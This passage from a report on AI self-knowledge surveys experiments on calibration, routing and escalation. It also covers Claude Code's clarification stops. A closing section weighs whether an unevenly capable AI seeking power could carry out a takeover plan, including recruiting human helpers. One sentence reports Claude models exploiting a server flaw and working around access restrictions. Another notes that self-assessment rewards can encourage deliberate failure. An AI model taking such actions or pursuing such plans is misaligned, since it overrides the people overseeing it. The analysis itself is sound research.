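In another experiment, Wang gave 11 models about 150 tasks that depended on a skill without naming it, much as adapting a recipe for more guests depends on arithmetic. A model that knows it is weak at arithmetic should be less confident on such tasks. The average correlation between a model's accuracy in the hidden skill and its signs of confidence was only 0.02 to 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match. Wang averaged the correlations without their plus or minus signs, so chance alone would produce a figure slightly above zero.

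The models also learned little from experience. After feedback on their answers in one subject, most bet about as much on further questions in that subject as on questions in an unrelated one. The Claude Sonnet models in the contract experiment did respond to their results, but mostly by accepting less work in general.

### A router that hands over half the work

Wang's main experiment used 597 tasks to test what the models did with their scores. Each task had two parts that needed different skills. A model could answer a part itself, use a tool or pass the part to someone else. Wang called a subject weak for a model if the model's accuracy there was below its median across the eight subjects. A confident failure was a part in a weak subject that the model answered itself and got wrong. The table gives confident failures as a share of all parts in weak subjects.

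| Who decides | Confident failures |
|---|---|
| The model, without its scores | 60.0% |
| The model, after seeing its scores | 60.5% |
| The model, after seeing its scores and instructions to act on them | 51.4% |
| A separate router that applies the scores | 14.3% |

Showing the models their scores did not change how often they failed in this way, and instructions helped only a little. Wang concludes that the models are weak at control, not monitoring, and that developers should rely on outside constraints instead of better self-knowledge.

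The first part of this conclusion has some support, because a model that knows which subjects it is bad at and carries on as before clearly has a control problem. The fall to 14.3% is much weaker evidence for the router, because a part handed to another person or tool can't count as a confident failure, even if that person or tool gets it wrong. A router that escalated everything would have no confident failures, and Wang's router escalated about half of the work.

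A fairer measure is how many of those escalations were necessary. According to Wang, the models would have failed on 61.3% of the parts that the router escalated, so it prevented about 1.6 failures for each needless escalation. But without the router, 11 of these models gave wrong answers on about 57% of all parts. Escalating parts at random would therefore have prevented about 1.3 failures for each needless escalation.

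Wang also estimated how often the final answer would be right, whether or not the work was escalated. In a sample of 540 escalated parts, the people and tools that took over were right only 50% of the time. With that help, the router raised the success rate from 37% to 47%. Escalating the same share of the work at random would have raised it to about 44%, so the router's choice of parts added only three or four percentage points. Escalating everything would have raised it to 50%.

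The deferral rule leads to the same answer when help is free, because these models were so weak that even mediocre helpers usually did better. The router makes more sense if help is scarce or expensive, because it chooses somewhat better than chance. Its advantage over escalating everything would have to come from the work it saves, which a count of confident failures doesn't measure.

Another of Wang's comparisons casts doubt on the idea that monitoring was good enough. Wang used records of the models working without a router to calculate what would have happened if a router had escalated 48% of the parts based on the models' own confidence about each one. Three versions of this method would have cut confident failures by 49% to 52%. Escalating 48% of the parts at random would have cut them by 48%, so the models' confidence was almost useless for choosing what to escalate. The router in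 the main experiment did better because it used scores from a large test, which is knowledge about the model but not self-knowledge.

In the same comparison, routing by subject removed every confident failure. This was nearly guaranteed, because the measure counts only the parts in weak subjects and routing by subject escalated all of them. The confidence-based methods also used some of their escalations on strong subjects, where preventing a failure did not improve their score.

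The exact figures deserve caution for other reasons too. MIRROR has a single author, and the models it tested are well behind the best of late 2026. Wang gives the router's reduction in confident failures as 76% in the main results, 62% in one table and 53% to 61% in a check using different definitions of a weak subject. The worst model's failure rate is 94% in the text, but the main table lists DeepSeek-V3 at 100%. One chart refers to 10 models in its title and 16 in its caption. About 28% of the records in the action test were missing because requests to the models had failed. When Wang counted missing answers as wrong, the reduction was about 56%, so the router still seems to reduce confident failures.

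Twenty people also tried the tasks and had no confident failures, but they had done almost perfectly on the earlier questions, so they had few weaknesses to recognise.

### What Claude Code stops to ask about

Agents in everyday use already hand some decisions back to people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it.

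Anthropic suggests that Claude therefore has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that it may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing anything, may also affect how often it asks.

The reasons for stopping matter more here than the number of stops. These were the most common ones.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
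|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

At least 13% of the stops, and perhaps as many as 48%, were about what the user wanted. An agent that could repair any login page would still need to ask whether the company wants customers to sign in with a password or a code sent by text message. Complex tasks involve more choices like this, so they would lead to more questions even if the agent never doubted its ability. None of the common reasons for stopping is clearly a request for someone else to take over because the work is too hard.

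Some of the stops in these categories may reflect doubts about competence. An agent might offer two approaches because it can't tell which will work, or ask for test results because it doesn't trust its repair. Claude sorted the stops into categories, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't check its sorting because privacy rules kept them from reading the sessions. Still, the figures give little reason to treat the number of questions an agent asks as a measure of how well it knows its limits.

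Users' interruptions give a rough idea of the questions that Claude Code failed to ask. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In some of those cases, the agent had probably gone ahead when it should have stopped. A direct test would compare sessions of similar difficulty and check whether the agent asked questions in those where its work would otherwise have failed. Anthropic did not publish such a comparison.

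Anthropic found that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better self-knowledge could have contributed to this, but a more skilled agent needs less help whether or not it knows its limits.

### Being able and being allowed

The last two reasons in the table, which account for 23% of the stops, concern permission. An agent may be competent to do the work, meaning that it can do it to the required standard, but lack permission because nobody with the authority to approve the work has done so. For example, an agent may be 99% sure that it can fix the login fault by resetting every customer's password. It should still ask first, because the company may not want thousands of customers locked out of their accounts.

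Confidence doesn't help with this decision. Under a rule that compares the agent's chance of success with a threshold, the agent would go ahead unless someone had counted an unauthorised reset as a failure. Raising the threshold from 75% to 95% would make the agent hand over more difficult repairs but still let it reset the passwords. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that, during tests and internal use, Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. In these cases, the models had the skill to do things they should not have done.

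A company can enforce many limits on an agent's permissions without relying on the agent's judgement. It can withhold a password, or have software block certain commands until a person approves them. It can enforce limits on competence in a similar way only if it already knows which kinds of work the agent does badly, for example from test scores like those Wang's router used. When a fault is unlike anything in the company's records, no such rule applies, and the decision to hand over depends on the agent's own estimate of whether it can do the work.

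## Training a model to judge itself

The fine-tuning on stated costs in the previous section taught a model to use an accuracy figure but not to produce one. Producing one requires different training, and the usual training may make a model worse at this because it rewards guessing.

### Grading that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

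Some errors like this are hard to avoid after the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, so the model must have memorised it. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The model could still decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues blame its failure to do so on the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One declines the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets four right and 36 wrong, and scores 64. A developer who picks the higher-scoring model will pick the one that guesses. United Nations University's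 *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* lists several widely used tests graded this way, including the software benchmark SWE-bench.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, because a few extra tests for made-up facts would have too little influence. A test might include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses three points. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns nothing, Chow's rule gives exactly this threshold, as in the login example.

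The argument explains why developers have a reason to prefer models that guess, but it doesn't measure how much overconfidence results. The AbstentionBench results for Tülu 3 fit the argument, since that model became worse at abstaining when its training began to reward only checkable answers. However, right-or-wrong grading doesn't train the confidence a model states when asked, so it gives the model no reason to write "99%" instead of "50%".

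### Rewarding honest probabilities

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the number too. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many replies and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The model reasons about a question, answers it and states its confidence *q*. Its reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the squared gap between confidence and outcome, known as the Brier score.

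Suppose the model outputs a confidence of 80%. The reward is 1 − (0.8 − 1)², or 0.96, if the answer is right, and 0 − 0.8², or −0.64, if it is wrong. If the answer actually has a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.3 × 0.96 − 0.7 × 0.64, or −0.16. Outputting a confidence of 30% would raise the average to 0.09.

In general, the model does best by stating the true chance *p* that its answer is right, which earns an average reward of *p*². Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. This second property doesn't hold for every penalty. If the penalty were the logarithmic score, another standard measure, a model with an even chance of being right would average about −0.19 by honestly stating 50% confidence, but it could get zero by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

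Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The table compares their reward with a reward for correctness alone. The calibration gap is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

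| Test questions | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Six other sets | None | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Six other sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Six other sets | Correctness and confidence | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

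After ordinary training, accuracy and the calibration gap add up to almost exactly 100% on both sets of questions, so the model must have stated close to 100% confidence nearly every time. The new reward almost closed the gap on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the model's confidence still ranked its answers about as well, but it was off by about 21 percentage points on average.

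The probabilities that the ordinarily trained model gave to the words of its answers already contained some of this information. They ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better than the new model's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72, but reached only 0.60 on the other six sets. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also aims to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

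### Choosing before answering

Damani and colleagues' model states its confidence only after it has answered, which is too late to avoid a wasted attempt. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to read a question and choose whether to solve it themselves or delegate it to a stronger model. When the researchers asked models to make this choice on mathematics problems without training them for it, every model, including those from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families, kept more problems than it could solve.

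To find out what each model could do, the researchers had it try every training question five times. They counted a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one attempt was right. The science questions were multiple choice, so the researchers required three right answers to reduce the effect of lucky guesses. The mathematics rule is lenient. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once in five tries, even though an agent with one try should usually hand that problem over. But stricter rules gave similar results.

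The researchers then compared two ways of teaching the model to make this choice. In supervised training, the model imitated examples of the right choice. Some examples gave only the choice, and others added an explanation written by the model itself or by a stronger "teacher" model. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own explanation and choice, and received a reward of +1 if the choice matched the label and −1 if it didn't.

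Reinforcement learning needs some variety in a model's choices, but the Qwen3 models kept nearly all problems instead of handing them over. Training therefore started with questions on which a model's choice varied over 16 tries. Without this step, Qwen3-8B still kept 484 of 490 test problems after training.

They scored the choices with macro F1, which gives equal weight to how well a model identifies questions to keep and questions to delegate. A perfect score is 1, and Qwen3-4B would get 0.43 in mathematics by keeping every question. The percentages in brackets show how much of its original accuracy in answering the questions each model retained.

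| Model and subject | Before training | Supervised, choice only | Supervised, teacher's explanations | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.51 | 0.41 (13%) | 0.64 (96%) | 0.80 (101%) |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 0.51 | 0.73 (84%) | 0.60 (106%) | 0.75 (101%) |
| OLMo2-13B, mathematics | 0.67 | 0.28 (3%) | 0.79 (72%) | 0.89 (101%) |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 0.42 | 0.31 (21%) | 0.64 (88%) | 0.64 (102%) |
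| Qwen3-14B, science | 0.45 | 0.20 (7%) | 0.60 (95%) | 0.57 (100%) |

### Training that moves the boundary

The same network judges the questions and solves them, so training it to judge can change what it can solve. Across the six models, supervised training on the choice alone reduced accuracy to an average of 34% of its original level in mathematics and 20% in science. The labels were based on what the models could solve before this training, so they no longer matched what the models could solve afterward.

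Yang and colleagues therefore retested each trained model and scored its choices against what it could do after training. Over three rounds of this training on science questions, Qwen3-4B's choices agreed more and more with the old labels and less and less with the new ones.

Reinforcement learning left average accuracy at 101% of its original level in mathematics and 102% in science. It used smaller adjustments and a penalty for drifting from the original model, but these explain only part of its advantage. In a separate comparison, supervised training with a similar penalty retained 97.5% of Qwen3-4B's accuracy in mathematics but scored 0.66 for its choices, compared with 0.85 for reinforcement learning.

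The surest way to keep training from shifting the limits of what a model can solve is to leave that model unchanged and train a separate predictor on its internal activity. This approach scored about 0.70 in mathematics and 0.55 in science for the two models tested, well below the 0.84 and 0.66 achieved with reinforcement learning.

A steady average could also hide a model learning to solve some questions while losing the ability to solve others. Yang and colleagues checked for this on mathematics and programming problems. Training changed whether a problem was labelled solvable in 4.5% of cases, but testing the same model twice would change about 5.4% of the labels by chance alone. Training therefore changed which problems the model could solve very little, if at all.

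Rewarding self-assessment can also encourage a model to fail on purpose. A model that answers every question wrongly and always says it doesn't know the answer assesses itself perfectly. Yang and colleagues avoided this because their labels came from the original model, so failing later brought no reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) instead gave one point for a right answer and another for correctly stating whether the model knew it.

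With this reward, Qwen2.5-3B's AUROC on trivia questions rose from 0.60 to about 0.75. Its accuracy also rose from 36% to 51%, so the model became able to answer more questions while it was learning to judge which ones it could answer. In another test, Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-1.5B facts about invented events and then trained it to assess itself on ordinary trivia. It became better at telling which of the invented facts it knew, so it hadn't just memorised a list of familiar topics. Park and colleagues note that judging whether it can carry out a task, as an agent must, may be harder for a model than judging whether it knows a fact.

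### New subjects and stronger helpers

Yang and colleagues tested their trained models on 722 Python problems, although the training had included no programming. Before training, the models delegated at most two of the problems. After training on mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B delegated 124. It could solve 67% of those it kept and 15% of those it delegated. Qwen3-4B remained overconfident after the same training. It kept 80% of a set of medium-difficulty problems but could solve only 32% of them.

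The researchers also checked whether the models had learned only which problems are hard in general. They measured how often an unrelated model, OLMoE-1B-7B, solved each problem. After controlling for OLMoE's success, the trained models' choices still had a partial correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with their own success. When the researchers controlled for the models' own success instead, the correlation with OLMoE's success was only 0.04 to 0.09. This is some evidence of self-knowledge, but one outside model's success is a rough measure of general difficulty. A model more similar to Qwen3 might have predicted Qwen3's failures better.

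The choices were useful for routing. On the 490 mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B alone was right 69% of the time, and the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B was right 86%. When Qwen3-4B chose 73 problems to send to the larger model, the pair was right 80% of the time, compared with the 72% that sending 73 at random would have given.

A model also needs to know what its helper can do. Qwen3-1.7B failed on 49% of science questions. The stronger Qwen3-32B could answer only some of these, amounting to 30% of all the questions, and delegating the other 19% was useless because both models failed. Yang and colleagues therefore changed the reward to the chosen model's chance of being right, minus a penalty for using the stronger model. This reward follows the deferral rule, and it beat the other practical methods they tested. When the penalty was high, however, the model learned never to delegate.

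A simpler method can work better when there is enough compute for several attempts. Qwen3-4B answered each question five times, and the researchers measured how often its answers agreed. In science, this identified solvable questions better than the trained model's choice did (0.75 against 0.64), and in mathematics it did almost as well (0.78 against 0.80). But it requires five full answers, whereas the trained model needed only about 150 tokens (words or parts of words) to make its choice on a mathematics problem.

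All the trained models are small by the standards of late 2026, and it isn't clear that the method would help a large model as much. Among the Qwen3 models, the score from reinforcement learning in mathematics fell from 0.80 for the smallest to 0.75 for the largest.

### Escalation as a stopping problem

A model that keeps a task can still hand it over later. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), a small model decides after every step whether to continue or escalate to a larger one. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem.

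The small model updates its estimate of its chance of success as evidence arrives. If the estimate is 60%, the odds of success are 3 to 2. If the next piece of evidence is twice as common in attempts that succeed as in those that fail, the odds double to 3 to 1 and the estimate rises to 75%. This update assumes that, among attempts with the same outcome, each piece of evidence is independent of the others, which isn't true of real text.

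Let *b* be the current estimate, *q* the larger model's chance of success and *c* the cost of escalating, measured in mistakes as before. If *n* steps remain and each costs *k*, escalating now is better than finishing alone when

*b* < *q* − *c* + *nk*

This is the deferral rule with a penalty added for the remaining work. In Shaikh's simulation, *q* is 0.9, *c* is 0.15, *k* is 0.002 and there are 40 steps. The threshold starts at about 83% and falls to 75% at the end, because deferring later saves less work.

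But the formula leaves out a third option, which is to take one more step and then decide. A step costs very little here and may show whether the attempt is going well. Shaikh calculates the best thresholds by working backwards from the last step. They start at 2%, rise slowly to 8% and then jump to 75% at the end. Early on, the small model should therefore escalate only if it is almost certain to fail. If each step costs ten times as much, it should escalate immediately in nearly every case.

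In the simulation, the best thresholds gave 96.0% accuracy. The formula gave 93.4% at a higher cost, because it escalated 62% of tasks after the first step. A single fixed threshold, chosen by trying many, gave 95.8% at the same cost as the best thresholds, so varying the threshold over time added little.

Accurate estimates mattered more. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing attempts look like successful ones, accuracy fell by about ten points. The small model also escalated less often, even though it needed more help.

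Shaikh then tested the idea on 257 short Python tasks, with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B as the small model and the 7B version as the large one. A separate statistical program estimated the chance of success from the probabilities of the words the small model was writing. The estimate's AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. This is more encouraging than the earlier results in this report for coding agents, whose estimates often failed to improve as they worked, but Shaikh's tasks were far shorter.

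| Method | Accuracy | Tokens written, compared with the small model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 62.3% | 1.00 |
| Escalating after the small model finishes | 75.0% | 1.41 |
| Escalating partway through | 74.7% | 0.98 |

The small model escalated 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. The token count understates the compute used, because it counts tokens from the larger and smaller models equally. The test also used a fixed threshold, so nobody has yet shown that a changing one helps real models.

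### Asking about effort and ability

Developers may also get better estimates by asking models about things other than confidence. In *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), 12 models answered questions from 38 tasks and then gave seven self-ratings from 1 to 10, including their confidence, the effort the task took, their ability to do it and how pleasant it was.

Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence. For each model, the best of the seven ratings had an AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence on average. That overstates the benefit somewhat, because the researchers picked the best rating after seeing the results. Effort was most useful for reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked better for factual recall. Ratings of pleasantness and similar feelings added very little.

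The researchers also tested whether rating themselves beforehand helped models decide which hard questions to decline. The table shows each model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer.

| Model | Must answer | May decline | Rates confidence first | Rates effort first | Rates confidence, effort and ability first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
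| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 45.7% | 46.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT 5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.6% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.8% | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 27.4% | 27.8% | 27.0% | 29.3% |

Rating all three helped Claude and DeepSeek considerably and the others much less. Even for those two, part of the gain may come from declining more questions rather than judging them better. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report a score for how well each model chose what to decline, but it doesn't show whether judgment improved, because Claude would have scored about 0.84 by declining everything and its best score was 0.59.

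Gemini's ratings became more informative when it considered effort and ability, but it still answered nearly every question.

### Missing and outdated labels

Yang and colleagues could label mathematics problems because each has a known answer and a model can try it five times. A company that enters a new market may wait years to learn whether the decision was good, and its managers may still disagree then. The company can't see what would have happened if it had stayed out, or make the decision five times to see how often it succeeds.

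People or other models could supply the missing labels by judging the agent's work, but they may miss the same errors the agent does. In the consultants' experiment, graders preferred the recommendations written with GPT-4 even when these named the wrong brand. An agent trained on such grades would learn to be confident in persuasive mistakes.

Even good labels go out of date, and replacing them can take a lot of work. Five attempts at each of Yang and colleagues' 2,260 mathematics training problems come to 11,300 attempts. That is manageable when each takes seconds, but if each took a coding agent an hour, the total would be 11,300 hours of agent work. The developer might have to repeat much of this for every new version of the model. A new tool or harness can also change which tasks the model can do without updating the judgement it learned in training.

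Using a model's self-assessment to improve the model can also make the assessment outdated. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 2,500 medical questions, chosen largely because its trained judge would have handed them over. Accuracy on new medical questions rose from 42% to 57%, compared with 48% after training on all 50,000 available questions. The old judge would now probably hand over many questions that the improved model could answer.

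An agent can use its recent results to correct some of these errors, as the Claude Sonnet models did in the contract experiment, but only if it gets those results while it is still working.

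## Could an unevenly capable AI find the weak spots in a long plan?

Suppose a manufacturer asks an AI system to open a factory in another country. The AI has to choose a site, get permits, design the production line, find suppliers, hire staff and deal with the neighbours, among other things. It may do some of these tasks better than any person and the rest worse than a competent manager. People can take over the tasks it does badly, but only if somebody identifies those tasks before they go wrong.

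Writers on AI risk ask a similar question about an AI that seeks power against human wishes. Seeking power would also take a long plan with many parts, and some sceptics think uneven ability would ruin the plan, because the AI would sooner or later fail at something it didn't know it was bad at. Most of this debate is in blog posts and the comments under them, so it contains few measurements.

### The sceptical argument

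The argument has five premises:

1. The plan works only if the AI or a helper does every part well enough.
2. Because the AI's abilities are uneven, it would do some parts badly.
3. It hands over such a part only if it recognises its weakness there.
4. It does not reliably recognise its weaknesses.
5. A weakness that it misses leads to a costly failure, with no second try.

If all five are true, a long plan will often fail even when the AI is brilliant at most of it.

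In *The bullseye framework*, the blogger and computational physicist titotal points out that all people have mental flaws and all complex programs have bugs. He expects the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Developers will remove the flaws that affect the work they want done, but others will survive. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories, and it never hurt his chess. An AI built for ordinary work could likewise have serious flaws that matter only when it tries to conquer the planet.

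In the discussion of their earlier post, *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, titotal argued that an AI that had read every manual on backflips would still fail its first one. A commenter replied that the AI would know this, so it would choose a plan without backflips or learn to do them first. titotal answered that a plan to take over the world cannot avoid "backflip steps", and that nobody has enough data to practise them.

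This goes further than the five premises. An AI could know about every backflip step in its plan and still fail at one if it had no safer alternative and nobody to hand the step to.

### Twenty parts, three of them weak

Suppose the factory plan has 20 parts, the AI would do three of them badly, and it has an independent 80% chance of noticing each of those three weaknesses. It would notice all three 51% of the time (0.8³), so in about half of such plans it would keep at least one part that it gets wrong. If the chance of noticing each weakness were 95%, it would notice all three 86% of the time.

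| Chance of noticing each weakness | 1 weak part | 3 weak parts | 6 weak parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 26% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 74% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 94% |

Greater skill can make up for poor self-knowledge. An AI that is weak at one part of a plan and has an 80% chance of noticing does nearly as well as an AI that is weak at three parts and has a 95% chance of noticing each.

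These figures assume that helpers never fail and that the AI never fails at its strong parts. With a 1% chance of failure at each of the 17 strong parts, the plan would succeed only 84% of the time if the AI noticed every weakness, and 43% of the time if it noticed each one with probability 0.8.

The AI will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly doubts a fifth of its 17 strong parts, it hands over three or four of them needlessly, which is little extra work for a project the size of a factory. But the AI in this example judges itself well. Flagging 80% of weak parts and 20% of strong ones gives an AUROC of 0.80, well above what the coding agents of Kaddour and colleagues achieved. With an AUROC of 0.60 and the same rate of false alarms, the AI would notice only 40% of its weak parts and catch all three 6% of the time. It could get back to 51% by lowering its threshold for doubt, but it would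 then hand over about ten strong parts needlessly.

The calculation is too pessimistic if the weaknesses have a common cause. The AI might handle the permits, the neighbours and the trade union badly because it misjudges how local people will react. Once it notices this mistake in one area, it can look for it in the other two, and the chance of catching all three weaknesses rises from 51% towards 80%.

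### Choosing a plan without weak parts

There are often several ways to reach a goal. If the AI is bad at negotiating, it could propose enlarging the company's present factory instead of bargaining for a new site. The commenter gave this answer to titotal, and it is a good one for many ordinary goals.

To avoid its weak areas, the AI still has to know where they are, but rough knowledge may be enough. It is easier to establish that it has rarely negotiated than to predict whether it would fail in a particular negotiation. An AI that kept to familiar kinds of work would pass up some tasks it could have done, and perhaps the best plans. It could also still make mistakes in familiar subjects, as with the brand problem in the consultants' experiment, which looked like any other business case.

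Avoiding weak spots works less well when the goal is new. An AI planning to open a factory abroad can choose among methods with a known record, because thousands of companies have done it. A takeover has no such record, which is titotal's point about backflip steps. In *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, the blogger juggins argues similarly that existing knowledge came from people trying things and writing down what happened, so it can't fully prepare even an AI far more capable than people for something radically new.

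Another commenter on the backflip example suggested that a patient AI would put off any step it might get wrong until it had improved. But titotal argues that the AI has little time to wait, because a more capable AI with different goals may arrive first. The commenter accepted that whether to wait depends on how long the AI thinks it has and how quickly it can improve.

Waiting can help even if the remaining weaknesses are harder to notice. An AI with three weak parts and an 80% chance of noticing each one has a 51% chance of catching them all. If it later has only one weak part and a 60% chance of noticing it, its chance of catching every weakness rises to 60%.

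Some critics doubt that weak parts would remain. Erich, a commenter on *The bullseye framework*, argued that companies will train AI in many of the skills a takeover would require, including strategy, engineering and running large organisations. Another commenter replied that no person excels at all of these and that specialised systems would probably do best at each. Erich answered that AI models, unlike people, tend to improve at many tasks together, as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

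Models have improved steadily since then, which supports Erich, but practice at running a company only partly prepares a model for acting against people's wishes, because staff, suppliers and courts mostly cooperate with a company.

*The Problem*, an essay setting out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's position, expects weak AIs to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills" and strong AIs to be well outside the human range. A strong AI could still be very uneven, but that wouldn't matter if its worst skill were good enough for the plan. So the sceptical argument holds at most for a limited period, and the two sides disagree about how long that will be. One of titotal's critics noted that Go programs went from beating good players to beating the best in a few months. titotal replied that a program can play Go against itself millions of times, while self-driving cars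 took far longer than expected because they have to cope with freak events on real roads.

### Handing over or checking everything important

An AI can get help without identifying its own weaknesses. The manufacturer could have a lawyer read every contract and an engineer review every design, however confident the AI is. Similarly, in double reading of mammograms, a second reader examines every mammogram, however confident the first reader is.

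An AI that doesn't know where it is weak has to hand over much more work to cover its weak spots. If three of a plan's 20 parts are weak and the AI hands over ten at random, it has an 11% chance of including all three. Raising that chance to 49% would take 16 parts, and an AI that hands over that much isn't contributing much. An AI that notices 80% of its weaknesses and raises false alarms on a fifth of its strong parts has about the same chance while handing over six parts on average. A company can do better than choosing at random by picking the parts where a failure would do the most damage.

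titotal gives a reason to expect a lot of delegation anyway. The world's best triathlete would lose a relay race to a team made up of the best swimmer, the best cyclist and the best runner. The best AI systems may similarly turn out to be teams of specialised programs, with a manager program that matches requests to specialists and need not be especially clever. titotal finds this reassuring, since people could replace a manager that misbehaved. But it also weakens the sceptical argument, because a manager that always calls in a specialist doesn't have to know how badly it would have done the work itself.

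The manager still has to divide the plan into parts, choose who does each one and judge the results. If it is planning a factory and doesn't think to ask what the neighbours want, it won't assign that task to anyone, and the town may block the factory even if excellent specialists do all the other parts. Reviewing each finished part won't reveal the omission, so someone also has to review the plan as a whole.

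Delegation also depends on people being willing to help. The manufacturer can hire a lawyer, but an AI acting against human wishes can't openly ask for help from people who would stop it. Ihor Kendiukhov argues in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) that such an AI might still find helpers, because some people would find it exciting, agree with its aims or expect to profit. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) But volunteers would fill a gap only if they were good at what the AI does badly, and the AI would have to be able to tell whether they were.

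The AI could use fewer resources by keeping the work and getting a second opinion. Suppose a second checker is as good as the AI at noticing the AI's weaknesses, and misses them independently. The chance that both miss a given weakness is then 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and the chance of catching all three rises from 51% to 0.96³, or 88%. But if a part is handed over whenever either of them doubts it, the number of strong parts handed over unnecessarily also rises, from about three to about six.

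All of the benefit comes from the second checker's different blind spots. Let *s* be the chance that the second checker misses a weakness that the first has already missed. The chance of catching all three is then

(1 − 0.2 × *s*)³

With independent checkers, *s* is 0.2. If *s* is 0.6, the result is 68%. If the two checkers have identical blind spots, *s* is 1 and the result is still 51%, no matter how many more identical checkers are added.

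Reviewers built on similar models probably have a high *s*, because models tend to fail on the same questions. But *s* can't be calculated from the existing experiments, because their agreement rates include questions that all the models found easy. A checker that uses different evidence should share fewer of the AI's mistakes. For the factory, that might be a trial run of the production line, or a local resident asked what people will object to.

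### Rehearsals and records

An AI could also judge its competence by its results instead of by introspection. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua, an AI safety researcher, and several readers disagree largely about how much this would achieve. Hua had written that overconfidence in the first AIs able to transform society is a neglected danger. A reader called JG answered that any AI capable enough to be dangerous would notice its overconfidence after a few bad experiences and correct for it. JG argued that this takes almost no effort: "You just take whatever your confidence would be and adjust it down."

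Another reader, FS, described a more thorough method. The AI collects past cases whose outcomes it can look up and tests itself on them to see which way it errs, both overall and in particular subgroups. It then corrects its future estimates to account for those errors. An AI building a factory might estimate how long 200 past permits took and find that it is accurate about building permits but far too optimistic about environmental ones.

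FS thinks this could work on any given class of questions, but expects the first dangerous AIs to do worse than people in three situations. The true answers may be hard for the AI to get, for example if someone has to look closely at a physical object. People may spot a troublesome subgroup that the AI overlooks, perhaps by watching an animated chart. Or the AI may not have tested itself on a question that seemed unimportant until the world changed.

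JG replied that these are local problems and that the original claim was about general overconfidence. Both have a point. If the AI with the 20-part plan lowered every estimate by the same amount, the ranking of the parts would stay the same, so it would hand over more of the strong parts as well as the weak ones. To find the three weak parts, it needs to learn that it is worse at permits than at production lines, and FS expects this kind of knowledge to be patchy. JG accepted that an AI might have such gaps. The sceptical argument needs only these gaps, so it can hold even if JG is right about general overconfidence.

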